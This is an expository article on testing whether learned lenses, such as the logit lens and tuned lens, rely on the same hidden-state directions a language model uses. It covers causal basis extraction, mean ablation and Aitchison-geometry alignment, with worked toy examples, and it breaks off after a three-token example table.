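# Causal tests of learned lenses: does a lens read the features the model itself uses?

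## Learned lenses and the gap between decoding and use

A language model predicts the next word of a text through a long series of internal steps. A learned lens is a small function, trained separately from the model, that converts the model's internal state at one of those steps into a prediction over words. Researchers use lenses to follow a prediction as it forms and to look for content that the model computes but never outputs. But a lens can match the model's output closely while relying on parts of the internal state that the model doesn't use. Accuracy figures cannot rule this out, so researchers need experiments that change the internal state and record the effects on both the lens and the model.

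### Hidden states, the unembedding and interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the state it received:

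hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l, and Fₗ is the update that the layer adds to it. The update also depends on hidden states at other positions, through a mechanism called attention, but this notation omits them. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the last hidden state equals any earlier one plus all the updates in between. This running sum is called the *residual stream*.

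To make a prediction, the model rescales the last hidden state to a standard size (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Comparing a lens with a model means comparing two such probability distributions, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

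D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [ p(v) / q(v) ]

with the sum running over every token v. The unit is the bit. The divergence is zero when p and q agree exactly, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. Take a vocabulary of two words, "yes" and "no". If p gives them 90% and 10% while q gives them 50% each, D(p ‖ q) is 0.53 bits. Exchange p and q and it becomes 0.74 bits, so the order matters.

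In an *intervention*, an experimenter sets an internal value of a network by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, a network that evaluates a true-or-false formula. On one input, its first hidden value is −0.34 and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting that hidden value to 1.34 while keeping the input the same changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true", so the difference must come from the hidden value. Experimenters can inspect and overwrite any number inside a neural network, which is a level of access they rarely have in other sciences.

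### The logit lens and where it fails

The simplest lens needs no training at all. It takes an intermediate hidden state, pretends that all the remaining layers add nothing, and applies the model's own last step:

LogitLens(h) = Unembed(LayerNorm(h))

This *logit lens* dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write that on GPT-2 the decoded distributions move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The method does much worse on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, it gives no interpretable predictions for their sample text before layer 21. A variant that keeps the model's last layer helps only partly. On BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and Meta's small OPT-125M, the top prediction in more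 than half the layers is often the token the model has just received rather than a plausible next token.

The logit lens's output can be biased even where it looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average for the model's final layer. An unbiased lens would give each vocabulary item the same average probability as the model does. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits.

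The logit lens has two problems. First, the later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the unembedding then depends on a constant that the logit lens leaves out. Second, the format of the hidden states changes with depth. A few coordinates with very large variance appear at some layers and not at others, and the correlations among the remaining coordinates also change from layer to layer, often sharply at the last one. The logit lens therefore applies an unembedding suited to the last layer's format to states in a different format.

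### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* corrects both faults with two learned quantities per layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates. The square matrix A re-expresses the hidden state in the form that the unembedding expects. Together, A and b are the layer's *translator*. The model stays frozen throughout, and training adjusts only the translator, so as to minimize the average of

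D(model's final distribution ‖ lens's distribution)

over a large sample of text. Belrose and colleagues start each translator at the identity, which means that a tuned lens begins its training as a logit lens. They then take 250 training steps of 2¹⁸ tokens each, some 65 million tokens in all. The lens keeps the model's own unembedding. This saves a great many parameters, and a fresh unembedding for each layer took longer to train and often ended up predicting worse.

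The resulting lens has far less bias than the logit lens and predicts text better in every model family tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Both lenses remain in use. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of what can be learned from a model's internal states about whether its answers are correct, describes them side by side.

### What training on the model's own output settles

A tuned lens is a kind of *probe*, a map trained to read information from a model's hidden states while the model stays fixed. Most probes are trained on labeled data. For example, a researcher might run sentences with known parts of speech through the model and train a classifier to recover the part of speech from each hidden state. High accuracy seems to show that the model represents parts of speech.

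Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or what the probe itself learns. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states of the language model ELMo. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% accuracy on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Much of what such a probe appears to find in the model may therefore be something the probe learned from its training labels.

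Training on the model's output removes most of this worry. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's whole final distribution, including its mistakes. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 10% and a wrong word 60%, the lens does best by reproducing those probabilities. Belrose and colleagues argue that their loss therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning information beyond what the model has learned. This doesn't guarantee that the lens learns nothing extra, but it is an advantage over training on labels.

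A hidden state may hold several pieces of information that all predict the model's output, even if the model uses only one of them. The training loss compares only final distributions, so the lens can lower it by reading any of these, whether or not the model uses it. The lens can therefore predict the output by reading something that is merely correlated with the cause. The cause may not even be in the hidden state being examined, because later layers also receive information from other token positions through attention.

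### Two equal coordinates

For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, which are both +1 on half of all inputs and both −1 on the other half. The vocabulary is again "yes" and "no". The rest of the model uses only h₂, and sets the odds of "yes" against "no" at 9 to the power h₂. It therefore answers "yes" with 90% probability when h₂ is +1 and 10% when h₂ is −1.

Suppose we train a lens on this model, and its translator learns to copy the first coordinate into the position where the unembedding reads the second. The lens's odds are then 9 to the power h₁. Lens and model give identical distributions on every input that occurs, so the loss is zero on the training set and on any held-out test set. Any lens that reads the mixture w·h₁ + (1 − w)·h₂ also has zero loss, whatever the value of w, because the two coordinates are equal on all these inputs. The loss therefore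 gives no reason to prefer w = 0, which matches the model, to w = 1, which reads a coordinate the model never uses.

Setting one coordinate to its average value, which is zero, separates them at once. For an input on which both coordinates are +1:

| Hidden state | Lens: probability of "yes" | Model: probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), undisturbed | 90% | 90% |
| (0, 1), first coordinate set to its average | 50% | 90% |
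| (1, 0), second coordinate set to its average | 90% | 50% |

Erasing the first coordinate changes the lens's output by 0.53 bits and leaves the model's output unchanged, while erasing the second changes only the model's output. The intervention reveals this difference by producing states such as (0, 1). No text produces such a state, so more text would never have revealed it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. Its network takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the outer two a weight of zero. A probe can read i + j from the first unit and k from the third without error, yet neither unit affects the output. We can extend the example with a lens that adds the two outer units. This lens would match the network's output on every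 input. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and both lens and network return 6. If we overwrite the first unit with 9, the lens returns 12 while the network still returns 6.

### Decodable but unused, in trained networks

These two cases are hand-built, but there is fairly good evidence that trained networks also contain such idle copies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes information "leftover" from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model is trained, without taking into account how the model does its task.

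In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a probe can decode a property that is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from word vectors that other researchers had trained beforehand. When the team started from random word vectors, accuracy for this design fell to about 61%, still above chance.

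That experiment varied which information was useful to a network during training. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed information from BERT, a trained Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the hidden state, then deleted the directions (unit vectors in the space of hidden states) that the probe relied on. They repeated these steps until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained of the hidden state.

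Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%, so BERT evidently uses that information. A probe detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, yet deleting phrase-boundary information moved word accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. In the harder setting where BERT cannot see the word it has to predict, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from deletion. The deletion took place in the last hidden layer, so BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and carry the information along afterwards. Even so, the computation after the last hidden layer makes little or no use of the phrase-boundary information that a probe can read there.

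A model can also use hidden states from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recover the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contain the objects, but replacing those states no longer changes the model's answer. In middle layers, replacing them changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count. The paper also cautions that a large effect shows that a state matters, but not whether it carries the count itself or some intermediate signal. A probe is still needed to identify the information.

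Some probes do find information that the model uses. Belinkov also reports a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. More often, a probe probably relies on some features the model uses and some it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks hidden states down into many candidate features and separates those that only the probe relies on from those the model also uses. Erasing the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than erasing the same number of probe-only or random features. Inspecting the probe's weights does not reveal which features are shared.

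*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives the name *causal probing* to experiments that use a probe to remove or alter a property inside the model, then measure how the model's predictions change. A lens has no single property, such as tense, to remove, because its output covers the entire vocabulary. To apply this method to a lens, the experimenter first has to find which directions the lens depends on, then test whether the model depends on them too.

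### The two properties a faithful lens should have

Belrose and colleagues turned this into two requirements. For simplicity, they treat a feature as the component of the hidden state along a single direction.

1. Directions that are important to the lens should also be important to the model. If changing the hidden state along some direction changes the lens's output significantly, the same change should have a large effect on the model's output.
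2. They should be important in the same way. If a change to the hidden state doubles the probability that the lens gives to "dog", the model's output should shift similarly. Belrose and colleagues call this *stimulus-response alignment*.

To test the first requirement, they devised causal basis extraction, a search that ranks a lens's directions by their effect on the lens's output. The requirements do not depend on that search or on how anyone obtained the lens, so they apply equally to the more recent Jacobian lens, whose matrix is an average of the model's derivatives.

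The lens in the table above fails the first requirement because its only important direction is the first coordinate, which the model does not respond to. Another lens in the same family shows why a second requirement is needed. This lens has w = 2, so it reads 2h₁ − h₂, and it also has zero loss. If we start again from the input (1, 1) and set the second coordinate to zero, the model's probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 50%, while the lens's rises from 90% to nearly 99%. The lens passes the first requirement on this coordinate, because erasing it has a clear effect on both the lens and the model. But the effects are in opposite directions, so anyone who used this lens to predict the effect of editing the second coordinate would get the sign wrong.

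Neither requirement sets a threshold. Effects can be larger or smaller and shifts more or less similar, so causal fidelity is the degree to which a lens meets both requirements. The first requires that every direction the lens relies on matter to the model, but not that the lens rely on everything that matters to the model. Suppose the model in the example also read a third coordinate, independent of the other two, and a lens read only the second. That lens would predict less accurately and miss part of what drives the model's answer, but every direction it relied on would still matter to the model.

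## Erasing the lens's most important directions in the model

To test the first requirement, Belrose and colleagues began by searching for the directions that a lens relies on. They started from amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues had used to delete grammatical information from BERT.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Amnesic probing removes one labeled property at a time from a model's hidden states. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then deletes the directions the classifier relies on. Elazar and colleagues delete these directions by projecting the hidden states onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that it scores zero for every label. Each round removes as many directions as the property has labels. Removing information about where phrases start (two labels) removed 36 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing coarse parts of speech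 (12 labels) removed 264.

Removing 264 directions could damage a model whatever they contain, so a deletion counts as evidence only if it does more damage than removing equally many random directions. For example, when BERT had to predict a word it could not see, deleting information about dependency labels (each word's grammatical relation to another word) cut its accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%, the largest drop for any property in that setting. Deleting equally many random directions also cut it to 4.7%. By then the procedure had removed practically the whole hidden state, so the drop is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words.

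A second control tests whether a deletion removed more than the intended property. The researchers gave the correct labels to BERT's word-prediction layer as extra inputs and retrained that layer. In the setting where BERT's input includes the word, this raised accuracy after the part-of-speech deletion from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels can account for the drop in accuracy. (Adding the labels and retraining improves accuracy by three to four points even without a deletion, which would explain why the result exceeds the original 94.1%.) After the dependency deletion, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so that deletion had also removed other information.

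Amnesic probing trains classifiers to find directions that predict a label, without considering how much erasing those directions damages the model. Belrose and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe it as a search for the direction whose erasure most degrades a model's accuracy. A lens has no labels to delete, so they developed causal basis extraction, which chooses directions by the damage their erasure causes.

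### Influence and mean ablation

The method needs a number for how much a function depends on a direction. Let f be any function that turns a hidden state h into a distribution over words, such as a tuned lens. Let v be a direction, and let r(h, v) be the hidden state after erasing the information along v. The *influence* of v on f is

influence(v; f) = average over h of D( f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)) )

The influence of v is the KL divergence, in bits, between the outputs of f before and after erasing v, averaged over a sample of hidden states. It is zero if erasing v never changes the output.

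To erase a direction, Belrose and colleagues replace the component along it with its average over a dataset. This is *mean ablation*, and with h̄ for the average hidden state its formula is

r(h, v) = h + [(h̄ − h) · v] v

If a hidden state has a component of 7 along v and the average is 5, the erasure sets the component to 5 and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

Earlier work, including amnesic probing, generally set the component to zero. This can make an uninformative direction look important. Suppose the component along some direction always lies between 49.9 and 50.1. The component then carries almost no information about the text, but a lens may use it as a constant, like a bias term. Setting it to zero would badly distort the lens's output, while setting it to its mean, about 50, would change almost nothing. The mean is one replacement among several, and *Optimal ablation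 for interpretability* (2024) builds rival lenses from other kinds of ablation.

### Searching for the lens's directions

Causal basis extraction applies the definition of influence repeatedly to the lens at one layer:

1. Find the unit vector v₁ with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Among all unit vectors perpendicular to v₁, find the one with the greatest influence, and call it v₂.
3. Continue in this way, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are as many vectors as the hidden state has coordinates.
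4. Sort the vectors by influence.

The idea comes from principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. This method instead ranks directions by how much they affect the lens's output, so a direction along which the data vary greatly ranks low if it doesn't affect that output.

Without the orthogonality constraint, the second search would return v₁ again, or a vector very close to it. But the constraint also means that if a lens relies on two directions only 30 degrees apart, the search can return at most one of them. The next vector must be perpendicular to that one, so it captures only part of the other. The search therefore produces a set of axes for the space the lens reads, and the axes after the first need not match any single feature that the lens or the model uses.

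Unlike principal component analysis, maximizing influence has no exact solution, so Belrose and colleagues use L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that follows the gradient and estimates the curvature as it goes. They compute the influence on a single batch of 131,072 tokens, half as many as in one training step of the lens. Each search has fewer candidates than the last, so a perfect optimizer would find vectors in order of decreasing influence. But L-BFGS can stop at a local maximum and miss a better vector that a later search may find, so they sort the vectors at the end.

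The search takes a lot of computation. The hidden states of Pythia 410M, the model in the main experiment, have 1,024 coordinates, so finding a complete basis takes 1,024 successive optimizations per layer, or nearly 25,000 for all 24 layers. Training a full set of translators, by contrast, takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. Belrose and colleagues suggest that future versions could optimize a subspace of several dimensions at each step. They report this test only for Pythia 410M, although they trained lenses for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

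### Erasing the same directions in the model

So far, the layers above the hidden state have been used only to train the lens. Belrose and colleagues next run the model on a new sample of texts and store the hidden states at the chosen layer. For each vector from the search, they mean-ablate that direction, run the remaining layers, and compute the KL divergence between the model's original output and its new one. The average of these divergences is the vector's influence on the model.

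The ablation removes the direction at every token position at once. If it changed only one position, later layers could recover the missing information from the others through attention. Ablating every position makes no difference to the lens, which reads a single position, but the model's output at one position now also depends on the erasures at all earlier positions. The ablation can therefore affect the model's output through more paths than the lens's, so the two influences are not strictly comparable.

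Each vector is plotted as a point, with its influence on the lens on the horizontal axis and its influence on the model on the vertical axis. A vector that influences only the lens would fall in the lower right corner.

For layer 18 of Pythia 410M, that corner is empty. The Spearman correlation between the two influences is 0.89. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.) Every vector changes the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, but some change the lens's output by less, so the trend is flat on the left and then rises. An appendix gives the plot and rank correlation for each of the other layers, but the text discusses only layer 18.

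This is good evidence that the tuned lens at layer 18 isn't relying heavily on idle copies. But layer 18 is a fairly easy case, because only a quarter of the network remains above it and the lens has comparatively little computation to approximate. After the last layer, a lens that left the hidden state unchanged would be identical to the model and would pass any such test.

A point in the lower right would also have needed careful interpretation, because a model may use a direction in normal operation and still show little damage when it is erased. Later layers can sometimes rebuild the information from correlated directions that remain. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information at intermediate layers of BERT and then trained new probes on the layers above. When they deleted it at one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal.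 Deletions at higher layers lowered scores by 17 to 46 points.

### The two-coordinate lens on the plot

The earlier example illustrates a failure. Two coordinates of the hidden state are always both +1 or both −1. The lens reads the first and the model reads the second, and each gives "yes" a 90% probability when its coordinate is +1.

Erasing the first coordinate has an influence of 0.53 bits on the lens and zero on the model, which puts it in the lower right. However, the search would return the unit vector whose erasure changes the lens most, which is (0.92, 0.38), tilted from the first coordinate towards the second. On the input (1, 1), the component along this vector is 1.31, and removing it leaves (−0.21, 0.50). The lens reads −0.21, and its probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 39%, further than the 50% it reaches when the first coordinate is zero. The model reads 0.50, and its probability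 falls to 75%.

| Direction erased | Influence on the lens (bits) | Influence on the model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 0.53 | 0 |
| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.53 |
| First result of the search, (0.92, 0.38) | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Second result of the search, (−0.38, 0.92) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The tilt arises because a direction's influence depends on both how strongly the lens responds to it and how much the hidden state varies along it. In this example all the variation lies along the diagonal, so erasing a direction that leans towards it removes more of the hidden state.

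The lens reads nothing that the model reads, yet erasing the lens's top direction still has an influence of 0.10 bits on the model. Correlated copies cause the mismatch that the test is meant to find, and also make it harder to detect. We should therefore compare the model's response with its response for a faithful lens. If the lens read the second coordinate, the search would return (0.38, 0.92), with an influence of 0.83 bits on both lens and model. That is about eight times the effect on the model of erasing the unfaithful lens's top direction. Belrose and colleagues give no cutoff for the lower right corner of their plot, so calling it "empty" is a judgment by eye. A mild dependence on unused copies might therefore go unnoticed, though a strong one would stand out.

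### Directions that only the model uses

In two dimensions, the search has to return a second vector, and this vector leans heavily towards the coordinate that the model reads. In 1,024 dimensions, the search can fail to reveal a direction that only the model uses. Erasing any direction that the lens doesn't use leaves the lens's output unchanged, so the search cannot rank these directions and returns an arbitrary set of axes for that part of the space.

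Suppose the lens ignores a 100-dimensional space, and the model relies on a single direction u within it. Suppose also that hidden states vary equally and independently along these dimensions. If the 100 axes for this space are chosen arbitrarily, each will typically overlap slightly with u. Erasing one axis then shifts the component along u by about a tenth as much as erasing u itself would. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so erasing one axis has about 1% of the effect of erasing u. The plot would show 100 weak points and no sign of one strong direction.

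The floor in the Pythia result could come from a few strong directions whose influence is spread over many vectors. If 500 vectors had an influence of 0.002 bits each, the total would be one bit, about what a few strong directions might produce. The model could equally well depend a little on every direction. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could run the search on the model instead of the lens, because the definition of influence applies to any function of the hidden state. This would take far more compute, since every optimizer step would have to run all the remaining layers.

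Missing such directions is no error in the test, since the first requirement doesn't ask about them.

### What a rank correlation leaves out

A Spearman correlation ignores scale. If three directions had influences of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 bits on the lens and 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002 bits on the model, the correlation would be 1, even though the direction with the most influence on the lens barely affects the model.

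The correlation also gives every direction equal weight, though most of the 1,024 have little influence on either the lens or the model. If the lens's five most influential directions were the model's five least influential, and the other 1,019 were in the same order for both, the correlation would still be 0.97. Such a lens would be badly unfaithful, because five directions can account for a large share of its predictions. The empty corner in the Pythia plot is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.89. A better summary might weight each direction by its influence on the lens, or report the ratio between influence on the lens and influence on the model for the top ten directions.

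Influence also doesn't show which words change. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests learned features in a toy model whose true features are known, accounts for this by dividing the drop in the output that a feature should control by the average movement of all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation can't be distinguished from general damage. The ratio doesn't carry over directly to a lens direction, which has no single output that it should control. But erasing one direction can shift a few related words while erasing another with the same influence flattens the whole distribution.

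### High-variance directions and missing baselines

A direction's influence on the lens can correlate with its influence on the model simply because both take the same hidden states as input. For small changes, a direction's influence on any smooth function is roughly proportional to the variance of the hidden states along that direction, multiplied by the square of the function's sensitivity to it. The variance is the same for the lens and the model, even if their sensitivities differ.

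Suppose the variances along a set of directions are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of 10,000, while the squared sensitivities of the lens and the model are spread over a factor of 4 and are unrelated to each other. The directions' influences on the lens and on the model would still have a rank correlation above 0.95, because variance would almost entirely determine both rankings. The variance in actual hidden states can be very uneven. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that two coordinates dominate the variation from layer 4 onwards. They also cite earlier findings that ablating such an outlier coordinate can drastically harm a model.

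Outliers have misled lens research before. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a comparison in which a lens reduced to its largest values seemed to be the better one at 7 of 11 layers. But that lens produced only nine different top tokens, and the post attributes its apparent advantage to outlier dimensions.

The remedy is to erase other directions in the same way, as a baseline, and see whether they give the same pattern. Principal components, or random directions matched to the variance of the lens's own, would be a stricter control than ordinary random directions, which in a space of 1,024 dimensions rarely line up with the few along which the hidden states vary most. If principal components also gave a correlation near 0.89, the result would mostly reflect the shape of the hidden states. If their correlation were much lower, the result would be evidence of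 shared sensitivity.

Belrose and colleagues report neither baseline for this test, but they use one elsewhere in the paper, in an experiment on how interpretable a model's weight matrices look through a lens. They compared real matrices with shuffled ones and found that the tuned lens gave higher scores even to the shuffled ones. They write that without this comparison, the lens's improvement would have seemed much greater than it was.

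Later ablation studies show why such controls are useful. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing a probe's direction from one layer changed the model's behavior on 18.1% of statements, while removing randomly chosen features changed it on 0.7%. This gap rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) first checks whether each model's candidate direction is valid, then also ablates a direction that failed the check as a control. If ablating that direction also changed behavior, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some generic way. A similar control for the lens test would be to ablate high-variance directions to which the lens is known to be insensitive.

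The lens and the model also share the unembedding. A direction that the unembedding reads strongly can change the output through the residual stream, even if no later layer uses it. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines how much this affects measurements based on next-token KL divergence, the quantity behind influence. It studies features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many candidate features. Features better aligned with the unembedding tended to have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.375 in a public collection and 0.264 in one trained for the study, compared with roughly zero for the controls. The feature with the largest effect simply promoted the letter "k", and its effect was 12 times the second largest.

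The paper treats this as a sensitivity of the measure, not an error, because alignment with the unembedding reflects real content. It seems fair to treat the lens test the same way. Erasing a direction that feeds straight into the output words should change the output of both the lens and the model, and that agreement is real. But a lens that keeps the model's own unembedding has an advantage on those directions. Agreement is more informative for directions that affect words only after later layers process them, and a single correlation over all directions does not separate the two groups.

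### The part of the lens that no erasure reaches

A tuned lens also contains the bias vector b, which is the same for every input. Causal basis extraction searches for directions of the hidden state, and b isn't part of the hidden state. Even erasing all 1,024 directions together would leave it in place. Every hidden state would then equal the average h̄, and the lens would return one fixed distribution whatever the text:

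Unembed(LayerNorm(A h̄ + b))

A fixed distribution can predict reasonably well because some words are much more common than others. The forum post on GPT-2 reports a correlation of 0.656 between a lens's shared bias term and the logarithm of token frequency. It also warns that a lens can score well on rank-based measures by predicting commas and spaces.

In the extreme case, a lens has A = 0 and its output depends only on its bias. Every direction then has zero influence on the lens, so the lower right corner of the plot is empty and the lens meets the first requirement without reading anything from the model. A trained tuned lens is unlikely to be that bad at layer 18, but the concern grows in earlier layers, where later work found that the lens's predictions come mostly from its bias. A simple check would be to replace the hidden state with its average and measure how much the lens's loss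 rises. If it barely rises, the lens makes little use of the hidden state, and a high rank correlation at that layer is weak evidence that the lens reads the features the model uses.

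## Whether the model's output moves the way the lens predicts

Influence measures how far an output moves, but not which way. A direction could have the same influence on the lens and the model even if erasing it pushed the lens towards "dog" and the model towards "cat". The second requirement rules this out, since an edit that makes the lens favor "dog" should make the model favor "dog" as well. To test this, Belrose and colleagues used a measure from the statistics of proportions to calculate how similar two changes in a probability distribution are.

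### Subtracting one distribution from another

When the lens and the model start from different distributions, it is better to compare their changes using the ratio of new to old probabilities than the difference. Suppose an edit doubles the probability of "dog" in both, from 1% to 2% in the lens and from 30% to 60% in the model. The second requirement treats these changes as alike, and the ratio is 2 for both, but the differences are 1 and 30 percentage points.

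The statistician John Aitchison developed a geometry based on ratios for data that describe the parts of a whole. The Austrian Journal of Statistics' *Special Issue on Compositional Data Analysis* (2016) lists typical cases, such as the chemical elements in a rock, the fat and sugar in food, and the way people divide up their time. In *Aitchison geometry*, subtracting a distribution q from a distribution p means dividing each probability in p by the matching one in q, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

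p ⊖ q = rescale( p(v) / q(v) )

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so Belrose and colleagues describe the operation as subtraction in log space. If p and q are equal, every ratio is 1 and the result is the uniform distribution, which serves as the zero vector. Aitchison also defined addition (multiply the entries, then rescale) and scaling (raise the entries to a power, then rescale). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes how these operations and a suitable inner product make the set of distributions an ordinary vector space with lengths and angles.

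This geometry suits language models because a logit is a log probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Adding 1 to the logit of "dog" raises its probability by an amount that depends on its starting probability, but the Aitchison difference between the output distributions before and after is always the same. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) states that logits have the structure of Aitchison's space if we ignore any constant added to all of them. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), the distance between two models' logits equals the Aitchison distance between their output probabilities.

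Now suppose an edit turns the hidden state h into h̃. Belrose and colleagues call the change in the lens's output the *stimulus* and the change in the model's output the *response*:

S = Lens(h̃) ⊖ Lens(h)

R = Model(h̃) ⊖ Model(h)

Model(h) stands for the output of the remaining layers when they start from h. The same edit causes both the stimulus and the response, and the stimulus doesn't cause the response, despite the names.

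### Weighting tokens by the model's prediction

To compare S with R, we first take the logarithm of each entry and subtract the weighted average, using a set of weights w that sum to 1:

c_S(v) = log S(v) − Σ w(u) log S(u)

Doing the same for R gives c_R. The *weighted Aitchison inner product* is then

⟨S, R⟩ = Σ w(v) · c_S(v) · c_R(v)

with the sum running over every token v. The length of S is the square root of ⟨S, S⟩. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives a cosine, which Belrose and colleagues call the *Aitchison similarity*:

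similarity = ⟨S, R⟩ / ( length of S × length of R )

The similarity is a weighted correlation across the vocabulary between the lens's changes in log probability and the model's. It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the base of the logarithm. This similarity is the stimulus-response alignment for an edit, and two outputs count as moving "in the same direction" whenever the inner product is positive.

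Aitchison's original inner product weights every entry equally, which would be a poor choice here because nearly all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary are very unlikely at any given position. Suppose ten tokens share 99% of the probability, and the lens and the model agree perfectly on how these ten change. Suppose also that changes among the other tokens are of similar size in log terms but unrelated between lens and model. With equal weights, the similarity would be close to zero, because the ten tokens are only 0.02% of the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues instead weight each token by the probability the model gave it before the edit, which would make the similarity about 0.99 in this example.

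The weighted inner product comes from *Changing the Reference Measure in the Simplex and Its Weighting Effects* (Egozcue and Pawlowsky-Glahn, 2016). Minor parts of a whole, especially badly measured ones, can dominate the distances between samples. Dropping those parts is often too drastic, so the method reduces their weight instead. As the weight of a part shrinks towards zero, the geometry approaches that of the remaining parts alone. For a lens, the comparison is therefore close to one made only among tokens to which the model gave high probability.

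These weights also connect the similarity to influence. For small changes, the squared length of the response is proportional to the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit, and influence is an average of that divergence. Influence therefore measures how far the model's output moves, while the similarity measures the direction of that movement in nearly the same units.

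The drawback is that a token's weight depends on its probability before the edit. Raising a token from 0.01% to 10% gives a response of about the same length as raising one from 1% to 2%. Most people would find the first change far more striking, and it is the kind an experimenter wants when trying to introduce a new word. *Changing reference measure in Bayes spaces with applications to functional data analysis* (2019) recommends choosing weights to fit the purpose of the analysis. Taking the weights from the original output is sensible when testing whether a disturbance affects the model's current candidates as the lens predicts. For edits meant to introduce a new word, an average of the outputs before and after the edit would probably be better.

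### A three-token example

In an example with a vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "horse", an edit changes the lens's output from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.45, 0.3), so its most likely word changes from "cat" to "dog". The same edit changes the model's output from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). The calculation uses the model's original probabilities as weights and takes logarithms to base 2.

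| | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lens: new probability ÷ old | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lens: logarithm of the ratio | −1 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Lens: after subtracting the weighted average (−0.366) | −0.634 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Model: new probability ÷ old | 0.667 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model: logarithm of the ratio | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Model: after subtracting the weighted average (−0.117) | −0.468 | 0.702 | 0.702 |

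(Rescaling the ratios to sum to 1 would add the same constant to all three logarithms, and subtracting the average removes it again, so the table skips that step.)

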